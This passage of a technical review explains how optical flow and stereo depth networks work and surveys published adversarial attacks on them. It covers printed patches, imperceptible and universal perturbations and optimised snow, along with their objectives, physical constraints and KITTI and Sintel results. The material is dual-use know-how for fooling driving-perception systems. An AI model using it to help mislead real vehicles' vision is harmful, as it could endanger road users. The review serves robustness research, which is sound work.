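# Adversarial patches against optical flow, stereo depth and multi-frame vision

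## Optical flow, stereo depth and adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a visible, localised pattern that makes a neural network give a wrong output. The pattern can change the pixels it covers by any amount, and attackers usually find it by numerical optimisation. They can paste it into an image file or print it and put it in front of a camera. Researchers first made patches against image classifiers, which assign a label to a single picture.

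Other vision networks compare images. An optical flow network takes two successive video frames and estimates how far each pixel has moved. A stereo network takes the views of two cameras set side by side and estimates how far away each point is. *Attacking Optical Flow* (Ranjan, Janai and colleagues, 2019) showed that patches can also disrupt some flow networks. Later work examined stereo and longer video.

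Other software uses both kinds of estimate. *WAFT* (Wang and Deng, 2025) lists autonomous driving, 3D reconstruction and action recognition (labelling what people in a video are doing) among the uses of flow. Surveillance systems also use flow to detect movement. For stereo, *A Survey on Deep Stereo Matching in the Twenties* (Tosi, Bartolomei and Poggi, 2024) lists driving, robotics and augmented reality. Drones need small networks, and *Optical Flow Estimation using a Spatial Pyramid Network* (Ranjan and Black, 2016) presents one designed with phones and aerial vehicles in mind. *Ariel Explores* (2025) describes an underwater robot that estimates depth with a stereo network. These examples don't show how far commercial products depend on such networks. In 2019 Ranjan and colleagues wrote only that flow networks "could become an important component" of applications such as self-driving cars.

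### Motion and depth from a pair of images

Optical flow is the apparent displacement of each pixel between two video frames. It is represented as a field of two-dimensional vectors. If the pixel at (x, y) has the vector (u, v), its match in the next frame lies at (x + u, y + v). The displacement is called apparent because flow describes how the brightness pattern moves, which can differ from how the object moves. For example, a smooth, evenly lit ball can spin in place without changing the brightness pattern, so its flow is zero.

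The classical methods start from an assumption called brightness constancy, which is that a point keeps its brightness as it moves:

I(x, y, t) = I(x + u, y + v, t + 1)

Here I is the brightness at a position and time. Horn and Schunck, in *Determining Optical Flow*, wrote the same idea as dE/dt = 0, with E for brightness. The chain rule then gives one linear equation per pixel:

(∂E/∂x)·u + (∂E/∂y)·v + ∂E/∂t = 0

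One equation cannot determine both components of a pixel's motion. Horn and Schunck (1981) gave the example of a pattern whose brightness varies in only one direction. Sliding it in the other direction doesn't change the brightness at any point, so no local measurement can recover that part of the motion, which is known as the aperture problem. Classical methods also assume that neighbouring pixels move alike, and search for the motion field that fits both the equation and this assumption with the least total error. Neural networks instead learn from examples to predict the field directly.

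Stereo is the simpler case. After a correction step called rectification, a point in the scene falls on the same row in the left and right images, and only its horizontal position differs. That offset, in pixels, is the disparity. Near objects have a large disparity and distant ones a small disparity, and the conversion to metres is

depth = focal length × baseline / disparity

where the baseline is the distance between the two cameras and the focal length is in pixels. Take a focal length of 700 pixels and a baseline of half a metre. A disparity of 35 pixels puts the point at 10 metres, and a disparity of 7 pixels puts it at 50 metres. Now suppose the network overestimates both by 3 pixels. The near point moves to 9.2 metres, which hardly matters, but the far one moves to 35 metres. The same pixel error does much more harm at a distance, and a patch study that reports only pixels leaves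 that out.

Disparity is flow along one line, so flow and stereo networks have a lot in common, and researchers adapt designs from each for the other. Displacements in high-resolution stereo pairs often reach hundreds of pixels (Wang and Deng, 2026, *WAFT-Stereo*), while those between adjacent video frames are usually much smaller.

### How a matching network works

Most flow and stereo networks of the past decade follow the same few steps, starting with feature extraction. An encoder with the same weights for both images turns each image into a coarser grid of vectors, each describing the local appearance. In the flow network RAFT (Teed and Deng, 2020), the grid has an eighth of the image's resolution and each vector has 256 numbers. The area of the input image that can influence a vector is that vector's receptive field.

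Next the network compares the two grids. It scores how similar each position in one image is to candidate positions in the other, and the resulting table of scores is the matching volume (the literature mostly says "cost volume" or "correlation volume"). RAFT's version compares everything with everything, using a dot product:

C(i, j, k, l) = Σₕ g₁(i, j, h) · g₂(k, l, h)

where g₁ and g₂ are the feature grids of the two frames, (i, j) and (k, l) are positions in them, and h runs over the 256 numbers. An image of 376 by 1,240 pixels, a usual size in driving data, gives a grid of 47 by 155, or 7,285 positions, and therefore about 53 million scores. A stereo network only has to compare positions on the same row, which on that grid would bring the number down to about 1.1 million. The cost of the full table is one reason why many flow networks compare each position only with a neighbourhood.

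Then the scores have to become a flow or disparity field. PSMNet, a stereo network from Chang and Chen (2018), in *Pyramid Stereo Matching Network*, does this with a weighted average. Its layers first smooth the volume, drawing on context from the surrounding image, and produce a cost c(d) for every candidate disparity d at each pixel. A softmax function σ turns the costs into probabilities, and the prediction is

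d̂ = Σ d · σ(−c(d))

This works well when one candidate has most of the probability. But if the probability is split evenly between 20 and 60 pixels, the average is 40, which matches neither candidate.

The last step is refinement. RAFT starts with a flow of zero everywhere. For each pixel, it looks up the scores around the point given by the current estimate, uses them to compute a correction, adds it to the estimate, and repeats the process with the same small module. Other networks warp the second image, or its features, according to the current estimate, so that they only have to find the remaining motion. Some networks refine the flow several times at increasing resolution, and most finish by enlarging the flow field to the size of the input.

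### The networks that recur in attack studies

*FlowNet* (Fischer, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first flow networks, in two versions. FlowNetS stacks both frames into one input and passes them through a generic encoder-decoder, which compresses the images and then expands the result into a flow field, without explicitly comparing the frames. FlowNetC processes the frames separately, then compares their features in a correlation layer, within a limited distance of each position. The two networks are otherwise similar, so comparing them is a convenient way to find out what the matching volume computed by that layer contributes to an attack. FlowNet2 is much larger, chaining several FlowNetC and FlowNetS modules and adding a component for small motions.

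SpyNet, a small network by Ranjan and Black, estimates motion using a pyramid of shrunken copies of the frames. It starts with the smallest copy, where even a fast car moves only a pixel or so, then warps the next larger copy by that estimate and corrects the remaining error. It has no matching volume. *PWC-Net* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2017) keeps the pyramid and the warping but applies them to learned features, and adds a small matching volume at each level. A search range of 4 pixels is enough because a one-pixel shift at the top of its seven-level pyramid corresponds to 64 pixels in the full image.

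RAFT replaced the pyramid of flow estimates with the all-pairs volume and repeated updates described above. Its successors, including FlowFormer and SEA-RAFT, kept a matching volume and the repeated updates but changed other parts. RAFT-Stereo applies RAFT's scheme to stereo by searching for matches along single rows, and Tosi and colleagues call it a game-changer for the field. CREStereo and IGEV-Stereo build on RAFT-Stereo.

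The newest designs are moving away from the matching volume. *Removing Cost Volumes from Optical Flow Estimators* (2025) reports that networks need one early in training but, with the right training strategy, can do without it afterwards. The flow network WAFT replaced it with warping and took first place on the main benchmarks, and WAFT-Stereo ranked first on KITTI's stereo benchmark in March 2026. *FreeFlow* (Bargatin, Yakovenko and colleagues, September 2026) removed the warping and the repeated updates as well. Its network has a mean error of 1.48 pixels on the harder version of Sintel, a benchmark rendered from an animated film, compared with 2.86 for RAFT.

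These networks may still match features between images. Warping places the features of two images side by side at an estimated position, and the attention layers in FreeFlow multiply features of one frame with features of the other, which gives a kind of similarity score. However, the networks in the older attack studies are built differently from the current leading ones, and a weakness in FlowNetC's correlation layer need not exist in a network without such a layer.

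### KITTI and the error measures

Much of the evidence on attacks comes from KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car driving on real roads. Its true flow and disparity values come from distances that a laser scanner on the car measured at the same time. These values have gaps because the scanner cannot measure everything, such as the sky. The 2012 edition contains only static scenes. The 2015 edition adds moving objects, with some help from human annotators. Its stereo part has 200 training pairs with true disparities and 200 test pairs whose true disparities are not public, so Ranjan and colleagues measured their attacks on the training pairs.

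End-point error (EPE) is the usual measure for flow. At each pixel it takes the length of the difference between the predicted and the true vector, and then it averages over all pixels:

EPE = (1/N) Σ ‖(u, v)predicted − (u, v)true‖

Average EPE doesn't show how the error is distributed across the image. An EPE of 10 can mean that every pixel is off by 10, or that a tenth of them are off by 100 and the rest have no error.

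The common measure for stereo is the D1 error, the share of pixels whose disparity is wrong by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5% of the true value. The 3-pixel condition is stricter up to a true disparity of 60 pixels, and the 5% condition is stricter beyond that. D1 ignores the size of failures, so at moderate disparities an error of 4 pixels counts the same as one of 80. It can also miss errors that would matter to a driver. In the example above, a 3-pixel error moved a point from 50 metres to 35, but D1 does not count it because the error must exceed 3 pixels.

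Even without an attack the older flow networks make large errors on KITTI 2015. Ranjan and colleagues and Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, both published baselines before adding their patches:

| Network | Matching volume | Unattacked EPE, Ranjan and colleagues | Unattacked EPE, Schrodi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetS | no | not tested | 14.33 |
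| FlowNetC | yes | 14.56 | 11.50 |
| FlowNet2 | yes | 11.90 | 10.07 |
| SpyNet | no | 20.26 | 24.26 |
| PWC-Net | yes | 11.03 | 12.55 |
| RAFT | yes | not tested | 5.86 |

The same network has a different starting error in each of the two studies, so comparing increases in error within a study is safer than comparing final errors between them. Percentage increases can also mislead, because doubling the error adds about 6 pixels for RAFT and about 24 for SpyNet.

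With baselines this high, it matters whether the attacked output is compared with the true field or with the network's own prediction on the clean images. The second comparison measures how far the patch moved the output, whether or not the clean prediction was right. If a network is 12 pixels off at some point and the patch shifts its prediction there by 12 pixels, the new error could be anything from 0 to 24 pixels. Over the same pixels, the change in EPE can never exceed the average shift in the prediction, but it can be much smaller. A steep rise in EPE therefore proves that the patch moved the output a lot, but EPE can also stay flat when the patch moves the output.

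Ranjan and colleagues optimised their patches against the networks' own predictions on clean frames, which let them train on about 32,000 unlabelled frames when only 200 annotated ones existed. They reported end-point error (EPE) against the true flow field.

Studies also differ in which pixels they count. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, compute D1 only over the patch's pixels. A D1 of 0.4 in their results means the network got 40% of those pixels wrong, which is a far smaller failure than getting 40% of the road scene wrong.

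### Where patches come from, and the terms for attacks

The adversarial patch in its present sense goes back to Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*. Others had already fooled networks with visible objects, such as spectacle frames made for one wearer's face and stickers for stop signs. Brown and colleagues wanted a pattern that would work in any scene. They optimised a patch p to make a classifier report a chosen label ŷ, averaging over random images x, locations l and transformations t such as rotation and scaling:

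p̂ = arg max E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

where A is the operation that pastes the patch into the image. In their demonstration a classifier labelled a photograph of a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch lying on the table, it answered "toaster" with 99%. A second paper on localised visible noise, LaVAN, appeared at about the same time, according to *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defending classifiers, but it stayed with digital images.

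A patch made this way is universal, meaning that a single pattern is meant to work on many images rather than one particular image. The attack is white-box if the attacker has the network's weights and can calculate which change to each pixel would raise the error, and black-box if the attacker doesn't have the weights. Brown and colleagues tested the black-box case by optimising a patch on four classifiers and trying it on a fifth. An attack transfers when a pattern made for one network also succeeds against another.

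Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of black-box attack. In a query-based attack, the attacker can run the target network as often as necessary and adjust the patch based on its outputs. In a transfer-only attack, the attacker gets no such feedback, so the patch has to work on the first try. Someone trying to fool a stranger's car is probably closer to the transfer-only case, although buying the same model of car would allow queries.

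Papers on optical flow do not always use "universal" and "black-box" consistently. Ranjan and colleagues call a patch "universal" when they have optimised it jointly on FlowNet2 and PWC-Net, hoping that it will work on other networks. They classify all tests of that patch as black-box attacks, including those on FlowNet2 and PWC-Net, whose weights they used to optimise it. Strictly, only the results on the other networks are black-box.

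Ranjan and colleagues found that in some optical flow networks, a patch covering less than 1% of the image disturbs the estimated motion far outside its own borders, even though these networks give a separate estimate for every pixel. Brown and colleagues had expected a patch to affect only its own region in a network that labels each region separately. They reasoned that a classifier learns to pick out the most salient item because it must give one label to an image that may contain several. Their patch worked, they argued, because it was more salient than any real object.

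## How a patch differs from an imperceptible perturbation

Most research on adversarial attacks looks for a change spread so thinly over the whole image that nobody notices it, rather than a conspicuous patch. Both kinds of attack can make flow and stereo networks fail, but they change the image in different ways, and a network that withstands one can still fail under the other. Failure under one kind of attack is therefore not evidence that these networks are fragile in general.

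### Two sets of allowed changes

Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, wrote the attacks on optical flow as a single optimisation problem. The attacker adds changes δ₁ and δ₂ to two frames I₁ and I₂, whose values run from 0 to 1, and tries to bring the output of the network F as close as possible to a target flow f*:

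minimise L(F(I₁ + δ₁, I₂ + δ₂), f*) subject to ‖(δ₁, δ₂)‖ ≤ ε

L measures the distance between two flow fields, and the changed frames must still have values between 0 and 1. The norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the change, so the choice of norm determines which changes are allowed. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of 0.02 lets every value move by up to 0.02. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change some pixels more by changing others less. The L0 norm is the number of values that change, regardless of how much each one changes.

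A patch is roughly an L0 attack, and Ranjan and colleagues describe theirs that way. Counting alone would also allow a few thousand changed pixels scattered over the image, so a patch needs the extra condition that its pixels form one region. With a mask m that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and a pattern p, the attacked frame is

I′ = (1 − m)·I + m·p

A patch replaces the part of the scene behind it, while a norm-bounded perturbation leaves the whole scene visible and adds a small change to it.

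A perturbation limited to 0.02 per value can be effective because it changes so many values at once. A pair of colour frames of 384 by 1,280 pixels has almost three million. Let δᵢ be the change to value i, and let gᵢ be the gradient, which is the rate at which the attacker's objective improves as that value changes. For small changes, the total effect is about Σ gᵢδᵢ. Under an L∞ limit of ε, the best choice is to change every value by the full ε in the direction that helps the attacker, which gives ε·Σ|gᵢ|. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and its iterative version, I-FGSM, repeats it in small steps. If the gradients were equally large everywhere, an L∞ attack with a limit of 0.02 would have about seven and a half times the effect of a 51-pixel patch that changes its values by 0.5, because the patch covers only about half a percent of the values. The linear estimate is unreliable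 for changes as large as a patch makes, so it explains the strength of faint perturbations better than it predicts the strength of patches.

### The same comparison in numbers

Schmalfuss and colleagues' Perturbation-Constrained Flow Attack (PCFA) limits the L2 norm of the perturbation to ε₂·√(2IC), where I is the number of pixels in a frame, C the number of colour channels and 2 the number of frames. Dividing the norm by √(2IC) gives the root-mean-square (RMS) change, so their usual limit of ε₂ = 0.005 allows an RMS change of up to 0.5% of the colour range, or about 1.3 brightness levels on the common 0 to 255 scale.

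Now take a patch of 51 by 51 pixels on a frame of 384 by 1,280. It covers 2,601 of 491,520 pixels, or 0.53%. If it changes every value it covers by 0.5, the RMS change over the whole image is 0.5 × √0.0053, or about 0.036, which is seven times PCFA's limit. (The patches of Ranjan and colleagues are round, and a disc of that diameter covers only 0.42%, which gives 0.032.) But the patch is the larger change only by some measures:

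| Measure of change | 51-pixel patch | L∞ limit of 0.02 | PCFA, limit of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pixels changed | 0.53% | up to 100% | up to 100% |
| Largest change to a value | 0.5 | 0.02 | no separate limit |
| RMS change over the image | 0.036 | at most 0.02 | at most 0.005 |
| Mean absolute change | 0.0026 | at most 0.02 | at most 0.005 |

The patch can be the smallest of the three attacks when measured by mean absolute change. Which attack is smallest depends on the norm, so a claim that a network is robust to small changes has to specify the norm.

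A patch could also obey both kinds of limit. To stay within PCFA's limit, the 51-pixel square could change pixel values by no more than 0.07 on average, which would make it a faint smudge. *Stereoscopic Universal Perturbations across Different Architectures and Datasets* (Berger, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) notes that a patch held to an imperceptible limit has little power to fool a network. An attack that faint needs to cover a large area to work.

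Schmalfuss and colleagues compared patches with imperceptible perturbations on KITTI. The patches were 102 pixels across and made by the method of Ranjan and colleagues. The perturbations were made by PCFA, and each had to work on every image. By a conservative estimate, the patch changes its pixels by 3 to 30% of the colour range, which gives an RMS change of 0.4 to 4% over the frame. PCFA's RMS change was about 0.5%, near the bottom of that range, but it moved RAFT's output by 3.52 pixels on average, compared with 0.76 for the patch. The gap was smallest on SpyNet, at 2.25 pixels for PCFA and 1.38 for the patch. The comparison favours PCFA somewhat, since the patch also had to work at any location and under small rotations. It also leaves out FlowNetC, the network that patches damage most. On the five networks it covers, changing the whole frame slightly was more effective than concentrating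 the change in a patch.

### What a real object has to obey

An attacker who can edit the image files can choose δ₁ and δ₂ separately, but one who puts up a poster can choose only a single pattern, whose appearance in each image depends on the geometry of the scene.

A homography relates two views of a flat surface. It is a 3 × 3 matrix that maps each point (x, y, 1) in one view to its position in the other, up to a scale factor. The matrix depends on how the camera moved and on the distance and tilt of the surface. To imitate a patch fixed to a static object, Ranjan and colleagues placed the patch at a plausible depth in the scene, used KITTI's recorded camera motion to work out where it would be in the second frame, and warped it with the corresponding homography. A patch stuck to the windscreen doesn't move relative to the camera, so its true flow is zero.

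In a rectified stereo pair, a poster that squarely faces the cameras shifts sideways by its true disparity. KITTI's cameras have a focal length of about 721 pixels and stand 0.54 metres apart, so at a distance of 10 metres the shift is about 39 pixels, and the attacker cannot choose another value. The same pattern appears in the right place in both views, so the correct match is still available to the network. Perturbations computed separately for the two images can make the same point look different to the network in each view, but a printed patch can't easily do this. It has to mislead the matching in another way, such as with a pattern that has several equally good matches.

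The camera also doesn't record the pattern exactly as designed. Printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show, sunlight and shadow change the brightness and contrast, and distance, blur and sensor noise remove fine detail. An attack that relies on exact pixel values will probably fail under these changes.

The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, the averaging over random images and placements that Brown and colleagues used against classifiers. For a pair of images the objective becomes

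p̂ = arg min E[L(F(A(I₁, p, t₁), A(I₂, p, t₂)), f*)]

Here t includes the pattern's position, rotation and size, and can also include the lighting. At each step, a program draws random images and transformations, pastes in the current pattern, runs the network, and calculates how each pixel of the pattern should change to improve the average. The transformations must therefore be differentiable, meaning the program can trace a change in the output back through them to the pattern. Athalye and colleagues used this idea to make 3D-printed objects that image classifiers mislabelled at different scales and orientations. For flow and stereo, t₁ and t₂ must also be consistent with each other, since both views show the same object at nearly the same moment.

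The method optimises an average, so a pattern can score well and still fail from some viewpoints. It also prepares the pattern only for the variation in the simulation. Ranjan and colleagues varied the size of their patches by 5% either way and the rotation by 10 degrees, and say that larger ranges take a lot of computation. A real car driving towards a patch produces much more variation. At KITTI's ten frames per second, a car driving at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres between frames. A patch that is 102 pixels wide at 10 metres was 88 to 90 pixels wide one frame earlier, and only 25 pixels wide about two seconds earlier, when the car was 40 metres away.

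Patch sizes in pixels also hide how large the object would have to be. The width in metres is the width in pixels times the distance, divided by the focal length. With KITTI's 721 pixels, the four patch sizes that Ranjan and colleagues tested correspond to these widths:

| Width in the image | At 5 m | At 10 m | At 20 m | At 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 pixels | 0.17 m | 0.35 m | 0.69 m | 1.7 m |
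| 51 pixels | 0.35 m | 0.71 m | 1.4 m | 3.5 m |
| 102 pixels | 0.71 m | 1.4 m | 2.8 m | 7.1 m |
| 153 pixels | 1.1 m | 2.1 m | 4.2 m | 10.6 m |

A patch that covers 2% of the image is nearly three metres wide at a distance of 20 metres, which is wider than most cars. At motorway speeds, a driver or braking system has to react to things much further away, where a patch would have to be even larger to cover the same share of the image. A tiny patch can cover the same 2% if it is close to the lens.

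### Perturbations made for one pair of images

None of these constraints apply to PCFA, and Schmalfuss and colleagues say they put destructiveness ahead of real-world use. The strongest form of the attack computes a separate perturbation for each frame of one specific pair. To let the optimiser search freely, it adds a penalty to the objective whenever the L2 norm exceeds the limit, and replaces the pixel values with an unbounded variable that a tanh function maps back to the range from 0 to 1. It usually targets zero flow, an output in which nothing moves.

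Before the attack, the flow that RAFT predicted on the KITTI test frames had an average length of 32.4 pixels. With an RMS change of 0.005, or about one brightness level, PCFA brought the output to within 3.5 pixels of zero. PCFA came closer to its target than I-FGSM on all five networks and at every perturbation size tested.

The most accurate networks were the least robust. RAFT and its successor GMA, which pools motion information from across the image, had the lowest errors on clean images, but their output changed the most under attack. SpyNet had the highest errors, and its output changed the least. Schmalfuss and colleagues see this as a sign of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but five networks that differ in many other ways are weak evidence that the trade-off holds generally.

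With an imperceptible perturbation, an attacker can choose almost any flow field as the target. Schrodi and colleagues used I-FGSM with an L∞ limit of 0.02 to make networks output the flow of a different street scene, and also a flow field in the shape of the number 42. On ten randomly chosen KITTI pairs, the attacked output came closer to the target as they relaxed the limit. The attack required the network's weights and the exact pair of frames.

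Stereo networks fail in the same way, which surprised Wong, Mundhra and Soatto (2020), who first tried the attack in *Stereopagnosia*. They had reasoned that stereo should be harder to attack than single-image tasks. One photograph is compatible with many scenes, so a network given only one has to rely on what it learned in training. Two views of a well-textured surface determine its depth by geometry alone, so a stereo network would have to fail to use that evidence to get the depth wrong.

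"Stereopagnosia" attacked three stereo networks on KITTI 2015 with perturbations that limited the change to each pixel (an L∞ limit). PSMNet stacks the features of the two views and compares them with learned filters, while DeepPruner and AANet compute similarity explicitly. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect on any of them, but at a limit of 0.02 a single FGSM step raised the D1 error from 3% to 97% for PSMNet, from 1% to 60% for DeepPruner and from 1% to 42% for AANet. The iterative version, I-FGSM, raised it to 100% for the first two and about 87% for AANet. The faintest perturbations mostly corrupted depth estimates in areas such as sky and foliage, where there is little to match. Stronger ones also changed the estimated depth of textured objects, although the outlines of cars and people often remained. The attack was somewhat less effective when it changed only one of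 the two images, but it still worked.

Wong and colleagues tested how far such perturbations depend on the exact images by adding some to the stereo pair recorded one time step later. They used the smallest limit, 0.002, and judged the results by eye because they had no true disparities for the later pairs. Errors persisted in the sky and some of the vegetation, where the perturbation still lay over similar structures, and disappeared where motion had covered or uncovered something. Schrodi and colleagues cite this as showing that the perturbations do not transfer well to the next time step, a firmer conclusion than the experiment supports. Wong and colleagues did not expect a perturbation to keep its effect on a different scene.

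Transfer between networks was also limited. I-FGSM perturbations made for PSMNet and DeepPruner caused errors of only 8% and 6% on AANet, while those made for AANet caused errors of 48% on PSMNet and 22% on DeepPruner. Wong and colleagues conclude that the attacks are not feasible in practice, since an attacker rarely has full access to a network, and I-FGSM took about 30 seconds per stereo pair on their hardware.

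### One perturbation for every image

Computing time would no longer matter if one fixed perturbation worked on everything. Such perturbations exist for image classifiers. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues made one for the classifier VGG-19 that also changed the answers on more than 53% of images for every other network they tested.

The evidence for optical flow is mixed. Schrodi and colleagues optimised universal perturbations on KITTI and found that accuracy fell severely at large L∞ limits, where the pattern is easy to see, but not at small ones such as 0.02. The exceptions were mostly frames with dark, uniform areas or fast camera motion. They concluded that flow networks are robust if attackers have no access to the image stream.

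PCFA's results on KITTI support this. RAFT's output was initially 32.4 pixels from zero flow. A perturbation made for a single pair of frames reduced that distance to 3.8 pixels, but a universal one reduced it only to 28.9. Using the same perturbation for both frames, as would happen with an object fixed to the camera, raised the distance only from 3.8 to 5.4 pixels for a single pair and made almost no difference for universal perturbations. So at least for this attack, working on unseen images is much harder than using the same perturbation for both frames.

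On Sintel, the animated benchmark, universal perturbations with an RMS change of 0.005 moved RAFT's output by 6.8 to 8.4 pixels on average, whichever of the five networks Schmalfuss and colleagues had made them for. GMA was almost as sensitive, while SpyNet's output moved by 2 pixels at most. Faint, universal perturbations can therefore cause a large shift even in black-box attacks, so the conclusion of Schrodi and colleagues looks too broad. It fits the KITTI results but doesn't hold for flow networks in general.

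Universal perturbations work against stereo networks. Berger and colleagues made one for the left image and one for the right, each by repeating a tile of 64 by 64 pixels across the whole image. During optimisation they averaged the gradient over all the tiles, so that the pattern's effect would not depend on the road being at the bottom and the sky at the top. At an L∞ limit of 0.02, the D1 error on KITTI 2015 rose from between 1% and 4% to 48% for AANet, 53% for DeepPruner and 88% for PSMNet. At 0.005 it rose to 8%, 9% and 29%, and at 0.002 the effect was negligible. The tiles made for AANet also raised the error to 53% for DeepPruner and 62% for PSMNet.

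This seems to contradict what Schrodi and colleagues found for flow at the same limit. Part of the difference may come from the error measures, since D1 counts small and large failures alike. That can't explain all of it, because Berger and colleagues also measured end-point error on FlyingThings3D, a synthetic dataset, and it rose from about 1.3 pixels to between 9 and 19. The two studies also used different networks and patterns. Stereo may be easier to attack, because all matches lie along one row and a single false offset can be plausible almost everywhere. The results fit this idea but don't prove it: under attack, the most common disparity in the output moved from about 2 pixels to about 50, which makes distant things look close.

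The damage was also uneven. Berger and colleagues found errors on 59% of vegetation pixels, compared with 17% for cars and 14% for trucks. The average over the image therefore overstates the problem for a vehicle that has to avoid other vehicles, although a false obstacle in the background could still make the vehicle brake.

Berger and colleagues suggest that an attacker could apply such a perturbation with a filter over the camera lens, but the results above come from patterns added to image files. A filter on the lens would be far out of focus, so it would have trouble reproducing pixel-scale detail, and each camera would need its own filter.

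### Simulated weather as a case in between

*Distracting Downpour* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2023) describes an attack that is visible and spread across the image. It adds thousands of simulated snowflakes, raindrops, sparks or patches of fog to a pair of frames. Each particle has a position and a motion in three dimensions, disappears behind objects closer to the camera, and appears in the second frame where its fall and the camera's movement would put it. The optimiser can shift the particles slightly and adjust their colour and transparency. The individual changes are large, but according to the paper, people cannot tell the result from ordinary random snow.

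Their results on Sintel are the average shift in each network's output, in pixels. Robust FlowNetC is FlowNetC as redesigned by Schrodi and colleagues to resist patches, and FlowFormer is one of RAFT's more accurate successors.

| Network | PCFA | Random snow | Optimised snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 11.8 | 12.0 | 16.8 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 13.8 | 10.3 | 16.3 |
| SpyNet | 7.8 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
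| RAFT | 13.0 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| GMA | 12.8 | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| FlowFormer | 14.7 | 3.3 | 7.1 |

FlowFormer has the largest shift under PCFA and the smallest under snow, while FlowNet2 shows the opposite pattern. The ranking doesn't fully reverse, because SpyNet and RAFT have similar shifts under optimised snow. The researchers' explanation is that accurate networks recognise single flakes as small moving objects, while less accurate ones spread the flakes' motion over their surroundings.

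Random snow alone accounts for about 70% of the shift for FlowNet2 and half of it for RAFT, so much of the shift is ordinary sensitivity to bad weather. Snowflakes also move, so even a perfect network would change its output at the pixels they cover. Nobody can arrange snowflakes, and *Distracting Downpour* presents the attack as a test of worst-case weather.

### Does an attacker need to hide?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that much of the research on small perturbations has little to do with security. They criticised papers that propose defences against such perturbations and justify them by the danger from attackers. They wrote that these papers had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" that matched no specific security concern.

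Gilmer and colleagues start from what a real attacker is free to do. The most restricted attacker is given an image and may change it only in ways a person could not detect. Less restricted attackers may change the image visibly as long as its content survives, submit anything that looks genuine, or submit anything that contains some required content. The least restricted may submit anything. Most of the defence literature assumed something close to the most restricted case, and Gilmer and colleagues asked for a real example of it. The attackers in their own examples have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match, for instance, has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but the viewers are on the streamer's side and will tolerate odd cropping or a large border.

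A patch on a road fits this criticism well. Drivers have no clean version of the scene to compare it with, and they often see posters, stickers and printed lorries. The pattern only has to avoid suspicion, and perhaps not even that if the attack is over in a few seconds. The attacker's main difficulties are the size, angle, distance and light discussed above, which an L2 or L∞ limit does not describe. Gilmer and colleagues also apply a stricter test, which patch studies don't automatically pass. If the attacker can reach the same goal more easily without fooling the network, for example by putting an obstacle in front of a car to stop it, the threat model may be missing something important.

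Researchers who use norm-bounded attacks reply that they are measuring something else. Schmalfuss and colleagues study how much a network's output can change when its input changes by a given amount, a relationship described by the Lipschitz constant. Calculating that constant exactly is intractable for large networks, but every successful attack gives a lower bound on it. If no change within the limit could move the output much, neither could sensor noise or compression of the same size, regardless of which attackers are realistic. Gilmer and colleagues explicitly allow for work with motives other than security.

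I find no conflict between these positions as long as each result stays with its own set of changes.

Even a proof that a network is stable against every change within PCFA's limit would not cover the 51-pixel patch, whose RMS change is seven times that limit. Resistance to patches doesn't imply resistance to faint perturbations either. Schrodi and colleagues found Robust FlowNetC about as resistant to patches as RAFT, yet PCFA moves its output by 13.8 pixels on Sintel, slightly more than it moves RAFT's.

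## Digital tests: patches pasted into video frames

Most of the evidence on patches and optical flow comes from edited image files. A program pastes a patch over a small region in both frames of a recorded pair, runs the network and measures how the output changes. It can repeat this on hundreds of scenes with known motion, which would be slow and expensive with printed patches. Ranjan and colleagues ran the first such tests on flow networks, and later studies mostly reuse their procedure.

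### Reversing the predicted motion

The attack tries to turn every flow vector around. Let (u, v) be the flow that a network predicts on the clean frames, and (ũ, ṽ) its prediction once the patch is in place. The optimiser looks for the pattern

p̂ = arg min E[(u, v)·(ũ, ṽ) / (‖(u, v)‖ ‖(ũ, ṽ)‖)]

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if the patch does not change the vector's direction, 0 if it turns the vector by 90 degrees, and −1 if it reverses the vector. E is the average over frame pairs, patch locations and small changes in the patch's size and rotation. The clean prediction serves as pseudo ground truth in place of the true flow.

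The cosine doesn't depend on vector length. If a vector keeps its direction but grows from 10 pixels to 100, the error rises by 90 pixels but the objective doesn't change. Reversing a motion of 1 pixel also counts as much as reversing one of 50. The attack therefore doesn't directly maximise the error that researchers report, and a different objective might do more damage. Schmalfuss and colleagues considered the attack too weak for measuring robustness rigorously. Schrodi and colleagues tried an objective based on distance instead of angle, but only against their own Robust FlowNetC. Its end-point error (EPE) rose from 9.95 pixels to 12.54 with the patch at the worst location, which they did not consider a significant drop in performance.

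For the white-box tests, Ranjan and colleagues made patches in four sizes for each of five networks. One of the five was Back2Future, a pyramid network that learned from video without labelled flow. They then pasted each patch at a random location in each of the 200 annotated KITTI 2015 pairs. The patch had the same position, size and rotation in both frames, like a sticker on the windscreen. None of the networks had been fine-tuned on KITTI. These are the average EPEs, in pixels:

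| Network | No patch | 25-pixel patch | 51-pixel patch | 102-pixel patch | 153-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 14.56 | 29.07 | 40.27 | 82.41 | 95.32 |
| FlowNet2 | 11.90 | 17.04 | 24.42 | 38.57 | 59.58 |
| SpyNet | 20.26 | 20.59 | 21.00 | 21.22 | 21.00 |
| PWC-Net | 11.03 | 11.37 | 11.50 | 11.86 | 12.52 |
| Back2Future | 17.49 | 18.04 | 18.24 | 18.73 | 18.43 |

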